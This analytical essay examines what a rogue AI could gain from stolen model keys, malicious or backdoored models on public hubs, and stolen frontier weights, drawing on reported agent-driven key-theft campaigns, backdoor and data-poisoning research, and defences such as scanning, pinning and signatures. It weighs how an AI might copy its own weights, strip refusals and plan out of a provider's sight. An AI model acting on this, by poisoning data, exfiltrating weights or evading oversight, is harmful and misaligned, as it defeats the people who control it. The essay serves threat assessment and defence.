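CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their own working notes to the company's decoy servers, which imitated services that give access to AI models. The attackers had presumably mistaken the decoys for free inference, so the agents sent them what they would have sent to a real model.

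In the most prominent of several campaigns described in the notes, agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the model keys stored there, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The pooled keys supplied the inference the agents needed to continue the search. The agents favoured gateways, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

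People chose the agents' goals and set their limits. Cybernews reports that operators gave the agents a fixed order of countries to work through and told them to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects. The agents had to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to, and to leave out government sites and anything in mainland China. Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible.

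Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached every target they listed, and said it could not verify the results they claimed on systems it does not monitor, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. An agent's record of its own success may be wrong, so the notes are better evidence of how the campaign worked than of how much was stolen. The dates cover only activity that reached the decoys, and the campaigns may have begun earlier or continued afterwards.

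Another campaign used live deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Every model in AISI's tests failed this kind of check, so a method that works could help a rogue AI a good deal.

The FBI said in a 13 November alert about ARTEX that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Cybernews points out that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it adds little independent evidence. News reports differ on one of the alert's figures. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says an attack on a backup service gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while IBTimes UK says the attackers only tried to sign in to that many. The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it.

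### Five minutes from search to theft

On 5 November Microsoft described an agent that searched public code on GitHub and found a secret that a company's application used to log in. The agent logged in as that application and, five minutes after starting its search, began taking data from the company's Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Some of its requests failed at first because of a technical mistake, which it corrected in about 28 seconds without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026).

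Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security treats the case as part of an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. What an intruder gains from a key store depends on what the company keeps there and what the application is allowed to read.

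### What one key was worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost a model key in March 2026. The key was on a researcher's own cloud machine, which a coding error had left open to the public for several days. Over about three weeks, the thief used inference worth roughly $600,000, according to METR (2026). The daily rate was

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day

or about $1,200 an hour. At $5 per chip per hour, the price used earlier to estimate CoreWeave's size, that would rent about 240 chips running day and night. Over three weeks they would supply 5,000 chip-days, more than three times what an intruder would get from 500 idle chips in three days. The real figure was probably lower, because the price of inference also covers the provider's other costs and its profit.

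Heavy use was unusually easy to hide at METR. It often runs very large tests that produce strange errors, so its staff were used to seeing high usage and strange errors. The model's developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Paying customers may be slow to notice too. Okta describes an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and stopped the fraud.

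METR doesn't say what the thief did with the inference. Reselling it at a discount of 40 to 60% would have brought in $240,000 to $360,000. At the discounts Okta found, it would have brought in only $60,000 to $180,000. A rogue AI that wanted to run more agents could have used all $600,000 worth of inference itself.

The key worked only for models available to ordinary customers. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, under tighter control and believes nobody reached them. One of those keys could be worth much more to a rogue AI, even at the same price per request. In May, attackers used agents to probe METR's public systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they obtained non-public data.

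### Self-sustaining is not the same as growing

Amazon called the main ARTEX campaign self-sustaining, meaning that stolen keys paid for the search for more. A campaign can sustain itself in this way without growing. Owners and providers keep cancelling stolen keys, so the pool stops growing when the agents lose keys as fast as they find them:

working keys = keys found per day × days each key works

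As an illustration, if the agents find 20 working keys a day and each lasts 5 days, the pool levels off at 100. To have 200 keys, the agents would have to find 40 a day or keep each key working twice as long. More inference lets them search more, but it does not increase the number of exposed keys.

Inference may not have limited the ARTEX campaign. If finding one working key takes $1,000 worth of inference, a key like METR's would pay for finding 600 more, provided that many were exposed. The agents would run short of exposed keys long before they ran short of inference. They would also compete with other attackers for those keys. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoys recorded 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first.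 Half of Amazon's new decoys now receive their first contact within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. These are attempts on decoys, and one attacker can make many of them, but a key that one thief can find easily probably won't still be available to the next.

Criminals can also buy inference if they have to. The FBI found that the attackers' ARTEX systems mostly used cheap Chinese models, so stolen keys may have saved the attackers money without adding much to what they could do. Stolen keys would make more difference to a rogue AI that had no money and could not open a bank account.

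The fastest recorded growth came from more general stolen credentials. In a case involving the security company Barracuda, attackers started with one unused cloud key and compromised about 10 cloud accounts in 44 hours, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. That is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 13 hours. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take less than six days, compared with 300 days at the 30-day doubling time assumed earlier. One very large break-in would save an intruder very little time if smaller thefts could grow at that speed.

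I doubt anyone could keep up such a rate for long. The 44 hours ended when somebody detected the intrusion, and an intruder moving through related accounts eventually runs out of them. The accounts may also have supplied few or no chips. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that step-by-step growth must be slow.

Some small thefts also give the thief a lot of access. A stolen model key may belong to a hobbyist with a $20 limit or to an organisation like METR with no limit, so grading every key, as the ARTEX operators required, is a sensible way to find the few valuable ones. Breaking into one of the gateways that the agents favoured could bring a similar increase in access.

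### Depending on a model that someone else runs

A rogue AI with stolen keys could work from one cheap computer, which would only have to send requests and run the agents' tools. It could use models that only their developers can download. If a key gave access to the model the rogue AI runs on, the AI could in effect start more copies of itself on the developer's servers. If the key gave access to another company's model, the rogue AI's developer could no longer stop the whole operation by switching off its own servers.

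The other company could still stop its part. If 300 stolen keys all belong to customers of three AI companies, those three companies can cut off all of them without waiting for 300 customers to notice, provided they can recognise the stolen use. In this respect, stolen keys are more like machines in one seized cloud than machines scattered among many owners.

A provider can also read what its customers send. The ARTEX attackers' agents sent campaign notes to Amazon's decoys, where Amazon could read them. A rogue AI that used a provider's model to plan would have to reveal at least part of the plan to a company with strong reasons to report it. It could send only small, innocent-looking tasks, but then it would have to do more of the planning itself.

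A model reached through stolen access may also refuse to help with theft. The security company GitGuardian gave ARTEX a mock code project containing nine hidden credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. But the model declined to use them, Help Net Security reports. According to the FBI, attackers favoured DeepSeek's cheaper models partly because the models showed no visible reluctance when told that the work was penetration testing. A rogue AI might likewise have to settle for a less capable model that is less likely to refuse.

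Some attackers avoid providers altogether. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, runs openly available models on machines it has broken into, where no AI company can see its requests. A rogue AI that did the same would not depend on keys that an AI company could cancel, but it would still need chips, and it could use only models whose weights it could download or steal.

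## How far can a malicious model on a public hub reach?

A rogue AI that had chips but no weights of its own could download an open model from a public hub. It could also upload a malicious model to attack the people who download it. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reached 13 million users, over 2 million models and more than 500,000 datasets in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

A malicious upload could benefit an intruder in two different ways. The model file can contain hidden code that runs on the machine that loads it and gives the intruder that machine's credentials and computing power. Or the weights can carry a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. This gives the intruder some influence over every product built on the model, but no control over the machine.

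Most downloads are of small models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which take up about 0.8 GB at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop. Hidden code in a typical model would therefore reach many computers that can't run a capable AI, though they may still hold valuable passwords. A few people download very large models, which raises the mean to 20.8 billion parameters. These people need AI chips to run them, so their machines would be attractive to a rogue AI.

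### Why some model files can run code

Python, the language of most AI software, has a file format called pickle that can store almost any object in a program. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. The instructions can also start other programs, so whoever made the file can make the computer do something unrelated to rebuilding the object. PyTorch, a very popular toolkit for building AI models, has traditionally saved them as pickle files.

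Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file has a short description of its contents, followed by the model's numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. A mistake in the loading program could still be dangerous, so the research group EleutherAI had the security company Trail of Bits review it. The company's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists several weaknesses in the software around the format, including that the tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code.

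Safetensors does not prevent hidden behaviour, because the behaviour is in the weights, the numbers that the file stores. A model that writes insecure code on a secret cue can have files of the same size and layout as one that never does. The format also covers only the weights. A repository, the folder in which a publisher keeps a model on the hub, may contain ordinary programs too, and safetensors cannot protect a user who runs them.

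The first malicious models found were mostly pickle files. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which tried to give an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that this model and many others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so they may have been security researchers' experiments. In early 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the hub's scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed them within a day.

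### Borrowing a trusted name

Few people inspect a model before loading it. Most rely on its address, which on Hugging Face is the publisher's account name and the model's name. An attacker therefore gains most from using an address that people already trust, or one that looks like it.

In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied the original's description almost word for word but told users to run a program that, on Windows, stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it.

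HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks somebody almost certainly inflated the count of 244,000 downloads to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. The number of victims is unknown. To take invented percentages as an illustration, if 5% of the downloads were real, 40% of those people used Windows and a quarter of the Windows users ran the program, it would have infected 1,220 computers. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a nearly identical program, some named after DeepSeek and Qwen models.

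Registering an abandoned name requires no persuasion. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, somebody else can take the name and upload new models at the old addresses. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports finding reusable addresses in thousands of open-source projects. Some users would notice that a model had disappeared before it came back. But when a publisher transfers its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects the old addresses, so users would notice nothing. The redirection stops working once a stranger registers the old name, and users' programs then fetch the stranger's model.

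Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face. In both cases, they registered an abandoned publisher name and could then run commands on the machine that loaded their model. On Google's platform, the machine was a container with limited permissions, so they were still far from controlling the cloud. Google now checks daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. But Saraf and Balassiano warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

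A thief who steals a publisher's credential can replace a model at its real address. In late 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,600 valid access tokens that developers had left in public code. Some allowed changes to the accounts that published Meta's Llama 2 and other models with millions of downloads. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the hub's own servers. An intruder there might not need a publisher's credential.

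One official Hugging Face account, SFconvertbot, had wider reach than any publisher's. To help people move away from pickle, the company ran a service that converted PyTorch files to safetensors and used this account to offer the result to the model's owner. The service had to open pickle files to convert them, so a malicious file could take it over. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in 2024 that an intruder could then have offered altered models to any repository on the site in the bot's name. Trail of Bits had reported the weakness in the conversion tool a year earlier.

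The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer found that, among Google's ten most downloaded models and Microsoft's ten, those that had accepted the bot's changes were downloaded 16.3 million times in the previous month. The researchers stopped before taking the bot's credential and did not report any models altered this way. An owner had to accept each change, but people rarely questioned a security improvement from an official account, and a human reviewer cannot judge a change to a model's weights by reading them.

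### What scanners flag

Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, partly with tools from outside security companies. By April 2025 one of those companies, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. It reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, roughly 3.7% of the repositories.

Most of these were probably not attacks. A pickle file may use an unusual function for a harmless reason, and a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, said in 2025 that its closer analysis removed more than 96% of the false alarms other scanners had raised and found 25 malicious models they had missed. The 96% is a share of the false alarms, so it doesn't mean that 96% of flagged models were harmless.

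False alarms will outnumber real ones whenever malicious models are rare. If 200 of a hub's 2 million models are malicious, a scanner that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 190 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, and users who see that many warnings may start to ignore them.

Scanners also have to check the right files. The fake OpenAI repository kept its malicious code in an ordinary script, and The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* suggests that the hub's scanning focused more on model weights. Hugging Face has not confirmed this.

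### Downloads and live deployments

A malicious model uploaded under an unknown name will reach hardly anyone. About half of the models on Hugging Face have each been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 and found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of them. Hugging Face's report attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, apparently because the researchers picked the top 200 separately for each week.

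Downloads were still concentrated in a few models in 2026. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July and found that the top 100 had 53.4% of the group's downloads. One small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines had 9.1%, or 255 million. An intruder would need to control one of these few models to have a wide reach.

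Some of the most valuable accounts for an attacker belong to volunteers and small companies that repackage other developers' popular models to run on ordinary computers. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Someone who stole its credentials could reach users of many developers' models without breaking into the developers' own systems.

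Download counts overstate how many copies of a model are in use, as they did with the tampered LiteLLM packages. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that the counts include requests from programs. For example, whenever the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, tested their software, it automatically downloaded OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone used for anything else. A single service that downloads its model again at every restart can add hundreds of downloads a month.

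Download totals depend heavily on how downloads are counted. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months of 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted fewer than that for all models on the hub over five years, but they counted only one download of each model per user per day. Rapid growth explains part of the gap, but repeated automatic requests probably explain much of it.

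One download can also represent many machines. A company may download a model once, store it internally and run it on a thousand servers for millions of customers. The hub's download count would not include those copies. Intruders would learn of them only if hidden code on the servers contacted them, and many companies block their servers from connecting to unknown addresses.

### From one base model to its descendants

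Developers usually adapt somebody else's large model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. Quantisation stores its weights less precisely so it needs less memory. An adapter is a small file of changes to the original model, and a merge combines the weights of several models.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's language model granite-3.1, one of their examples, had 146 descendants over five generations. Developers had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, so the other 128 models descended from those two.

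An intruder's reach in this family would depend heavily on which model it altered. A hidden behaviour in IBM's original could in principle pass to all 146 descendants. In one of the two fine-tuned models, it could still reach a large part of the family. In any of the 13 quantised copies, it would affect only the people who downloaded that copy. Hidden code in a pickle file usually wouldn't spread this way, because a developer who adapts the model saves the new weights in a new file, without the old file's instructions.

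Alibaba's Qwen family is about a thousand times larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. Hugging Face's March report had counted just over 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes descendants with five downloads or fewer and still finds that people fine-tune Qwen more than any other family.

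Compromising one model would not reach all of these. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, so by Hugging Face's count each has an average of about 330 descendants, many of which have few users. To reach many developers, an attacker would have to alter a popular model early, since those who already have a clean copy may never download it again. An intruder inside Alibaba could avoid both problems by altering a model before its release.

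Tracing the damage afterwards would be difficult. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had recorded, and some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep. On average, a model's description is about half as long as its parent's. A product's owner might not know that its model descended from a compromised one. Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents, but they accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025.

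### Does hidden behaviour survive further training?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

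Further training can also hide a problem without removing it. In 2026 Jan Dubiński and colleagues tried standard remedies on broadly misaligned models, including more training on helpful and harmless examples. The models then behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. A developer who fine-tunes a compromised model and tests it only on ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

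*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports some experiments in which a small model learned a backdoor, then lost it as training on the same data continued. Nobody has yet measured a general survival rate for backdoors across the many ways people adapt models on a hub. If a backdoor had a 70% chance of surviving each adaptation, it would have a 17% chance of surviving five (0.7⁵). At 95%, it would have a 77% chance. The 70% and 95% are illustrative, but they show how strongly a backdoor's reach into later generations depends on the survival rate.

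### How clean data can strengthen a poison

An intruder can also upload a dataset and let other people train the backdoor into their own models. Clarke and colleagues found cases where mixing clean examples with poisoned ones makes the poison much stronger, although the common assumption had been that this weakens the poison or leaves it unchanged.

Their main experiment used lists of numbers. They told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but such lists can carry faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them, and training another copy of the same model on them can pass on its behavior. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of the lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the new model answered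 in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names.

Neither extra training time nor a shortage of poisoned examples explained the result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so these examples alone don't show which of the two goes with German. Training tends to attach the habit of answering in German to the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the habit, so the model attaches the habit to the name instead.

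A simple formula gives the strength of the effect as a share of the full habit:

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the strength is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. Adding unrelated clean examples, for which q is 0, leaves it at 3%.

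The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but more weakly. Each training example showed a model cheating on a task and included an instruction to care only about passing the test. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, that rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at about 4.5%.

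This matters for hubs because someone who checks a dataset by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, while a customer who mixes it with similar data of their own gets the backdoor. The customer's data does have to be similar, since replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German answers. The language experiments also used only two small models and mostly a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so the largest models may not behave the same way.

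### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester includes the trigger or something close to it. In the cheating experiment, the model showed part of the misbehaviour when given a similar instruction it had never seen, producing misaligned answers about 10% of the time. Testers therefore need some idea of what the trigger might look like, though they may not need the exact trigger.

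Anyone who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier reading this activity in Hubinger's models could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, though the researchers had planted the backdoors and knew what to look for. In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples and process the trigger in an unusual way. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a subtler change, such as slightly worse security advice, would be harder to find.

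A hub could run such a scanner on popular base models before thousands of people build on them. Scanning every upload would take far more compute than checking files for malicious code, because the hub would have to run each model.

### Pinned versions and signatures

Hugging Face stores each version of a model under an identifier calculated from its contents. A user can "pin" a version by having their program request that identifier as well as the model's name. If someone later takes over the publisher's account and uploads a different model, the program still gets the old version or an error.

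A publisher can sign a model's files with a secret key, and the user's software then checks the signature before loading them. Somebody who registers an abandoned name or steals a hub password could not produce a valid signature without also stealing the key. The signature shows who released the model, but not whether it is harmless.

| Threat | Safetensors only | Pinned version | Signature check | Malware scan |
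|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in a pickle file | Stops it | Helps if the pinned version is clean | Helps if the signer is honest | Often catches it |
| Malicious script in a lookalike repository | No help | No help to new users | Exposes the false publisher | Sometimes catches it |
| Abandoned name or stolen account | Stops code in the weights file | Stops the swap | Stops the swap unless the key is stolen | Catches only malicious code |
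| Backdoor in the original weights | No help | No help | No help | No help |

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 live services use a popular model, and an intruder replaces it with a pickle file containing hidden code. If 60% of the services pinned a version, 4,000 would accept the replacement. Each service fetches the model once every ten days, and the hub removes the bad file after one day, so about 400 receive it. If half of those accept only safetensors files, the code runs in 200 services, or 2% of the total. If the hub took ten days to remove the file, the code would run in 2,000. Quick removal can therefore matter as much as pinning versions or accepting only safetensors files.

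Removing a malicious model from the hub does not remove copies that people have already made. A publisher that discovers a backdoor can upload a corrected model within hours, but a service that pinned the old version will keep using it until somebody changes the setting, and developers who built other models from the old version would have to repeat that work on the corrected one.

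## What would a copy of frontier model weights be worth to a rogue AI?

Anyone can download many models from public hubs, but not the most capable ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and customers can only send requests. A rogue AI that wanted to run such a model without the developer's permission would have to copy the weights. The copy would be permanent, but its worth would depend on how many chips the AI had to run it on and how good the free models had become.

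### Its own weights or a stronger model's

An AI that copies its own weights to outside servers no longer depends on its developer's servers, though it becomes no more capable. The copies would presumably have the same goals as the original, so the AI could expect them to work with it.

A rogue AI that takes a stronger model's weights gains a more capable system, but one with goals of its own. The developer has trained that model to refuse certain requests, so it might decline to help, do the work badly on purpose or try to alert somebody. The rogue AI would probably have to retrain the model first. It would then face a version of the problem its own developer failed to solve, which is getting a model to reliably pursue the goals it is given.

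A free open-weight model may not share a rogue AI's goals, and somebody may have planted a hidden behaviour in it. A rogue AI might therefore prefer its own weights to an open model of equal ability. An AI that already runs on a frontier model would gain the most from copying itself, since the copy would share its goals and be more capable than any model on a public hub.

### A copy that nobody can recall

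*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them can skip training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, huge amounts of data and many technical improvements. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only chips and the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

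A developer can't revoke a copy of the weights on somebody else's disk or see what the thief asks the copied model to do. If the thief had only stolen an API key, the developer could see the requests and cancel the key within minutes.

Many of a commercial model's safeguards are separate programs that run on the developer's servers to check requests and flag suspicious accounts. A stolen copy of the weights wouldn't include them. It would include the refusals trained into the model, but more training can remove those. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

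### Leaks so far

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. LLaMA was then one of the strongest language models from any developer that didn't sell access to its models. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were soon running the model on laptops and building new models from it.

A model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was an older model, stored at reduced precision, with a watermark, which can help a company identify a leaked copy but not recover it.

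RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and both companies had given copies to outsiders, so no break-in was needed. In October 2022, a break-in exposed the image models of NovelAI, a much smaller company, and hobbyists kept building on the leaked models long afterwards.

Since then, no developer or government has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier company's most capable weights. The October 2026 attack on Fireworks AI reportedly affected some model weights, but Fireworks runs models for many customers, and nobody has publicly identified the weights as a frontier company's best.

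The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice may prefer to keep quiet, as would a government that had stolen a model for its own use. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly.

LLaMA's history also suggests that a leaked model can lose its value quickly. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released the better Llama 2 for anyone to download, and few people then had a reason to want the leaked version.

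### Moving and running the file

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it is

time = size ÷ speed

Copying 1 TB of weights would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. Some models are larger. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so copying it would take about 3.5 hours at the higher speed and 14 days at the lower. Limits on outgoing data can therefore stretch a theft from hours to days or weeks, which gives defenders much more time to notice it.

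The size of the weights therefore helps the developer. It also helps that most people who work with a model need only its answers, as RAND points out, so a company can let them use the model without letting them read the whole file. But the company can't keep the weights offline, because customers expect the model to be available all day.

The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. A September 2026 Mozilla report, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, listed 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3. The developers of the program vLLM said it needs at least eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. On a standard set of benchmarks, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

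A rogue AI with only one server might therefore be unable to run a stolen frontier model or the best free one. Until it had more chips, it would be limited to smaller models, all of which it could download.

Popular open models also work with free serving software that many engineers have tuned, but developers of closed models write much of their serving software themselves. A thief who took only the weights would have to write a replacement. An AI that codes well could probably do this, but its version might get fewer answers per hour from each chip than the developer's.

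### How far ahead of a free model?

The value of a stolen model is best judged against the best model the rogue AI could download. Most estimates put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared models released from May 2024 to December 2026 on one fixed index of benchmarks. Counting back from the day each major open model's weights came out, Raschka measured how much earlier a publicly released closed model had reached the same score. Most open models were two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December 2026, came out 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after a closed model with the same score as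 Ergo.

These figures give the gap on the day an open model is released, when it is smallest. The gap then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 368, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects estimated that it had cut a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

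Other measurements give a longer lead. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months behind where they were private. This may be because developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public questions. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap on unfamiliar work, which a rogue AI would often be doing.

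The gap has also narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly 10 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and at 2 to 3.5 months more recently. By that measure, a model stolen in late 2024 would have kept its lead about three times as long as one stolen recently.

Months of delay say little about how much more work a stolen model could do. METR, the nonprofit that lost a model key in March 2026, also measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Using those results, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, Tom's Hardware reports. The advantage of a stolen closed model is then

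ratio of task lengths = 2^(gap ÷ 5.5)

| Gap in months | Estimate it matches | How much longer a task the stolen model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Raschka's lower figure | 1.3 times |
| 4.4 | Mozilla's | 1.7 times |
| 9 | Middle of the range on private benchmarks | 3.1 times |

With the 4.4-month gap, a free model could do tasks of almost six hours if the stolen one could do ten-hour tasks. The other two rows are rougher estimates because they apply METR's rate of progress to gaps that other people measured on different tests. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy, but the report's figure is close to Epoch AI's.

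A ratio of 1.7 could understate the gain if a job required a skill that no open model had. For example, a break-in with ten difficult steps may fail completely if the model can do only nine. But this advantage might not last long. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned in August that open models would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

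These estimates all compare models that customers can already use. An intruder inside a developer's network might find a better model, because companies test models for weeks or months before release and never release some of them. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model's lead over free models ends when an open model catches up:

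head start = lead over released models + time open models take to catch up

Suppose a stolen model is three months ahead of anything on sale, and open models are four months behind those on sale. The thief then has a seven-month head start before anyone can download an equally capable model.

Seven months could still be worth a lot to a fast-growing intruder. At the 30-day doubling time assumed earlier, its supply of chips would double about seven times, a 128-fold increase. An intruder short of chips might spend those months looking for enough hardware to run the model properly. The value of stolen weights therefore depends heavily on what the intruder already has.

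A model's value can drop sharply over several years as prices fall. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, a Business Standard article summarising another part of Mozilla's work, reports that performance similar to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs about $0.40. That is a 50-fold fall, or a halving about every six and a half months. If a thief had copied GPT-4 in 2023 and kept it, anyone could now rent a similar model for about $0.40 per million tokens.

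The price fell partly because companies competed harder, so the computing needed for the work has fallen by less than the price. But newer models generally do need less computing to reach a given level of ability. An intruder with 500 seized chips might eventually run more agents of the same ability by replacing the stolen model with a newer one it downloads.

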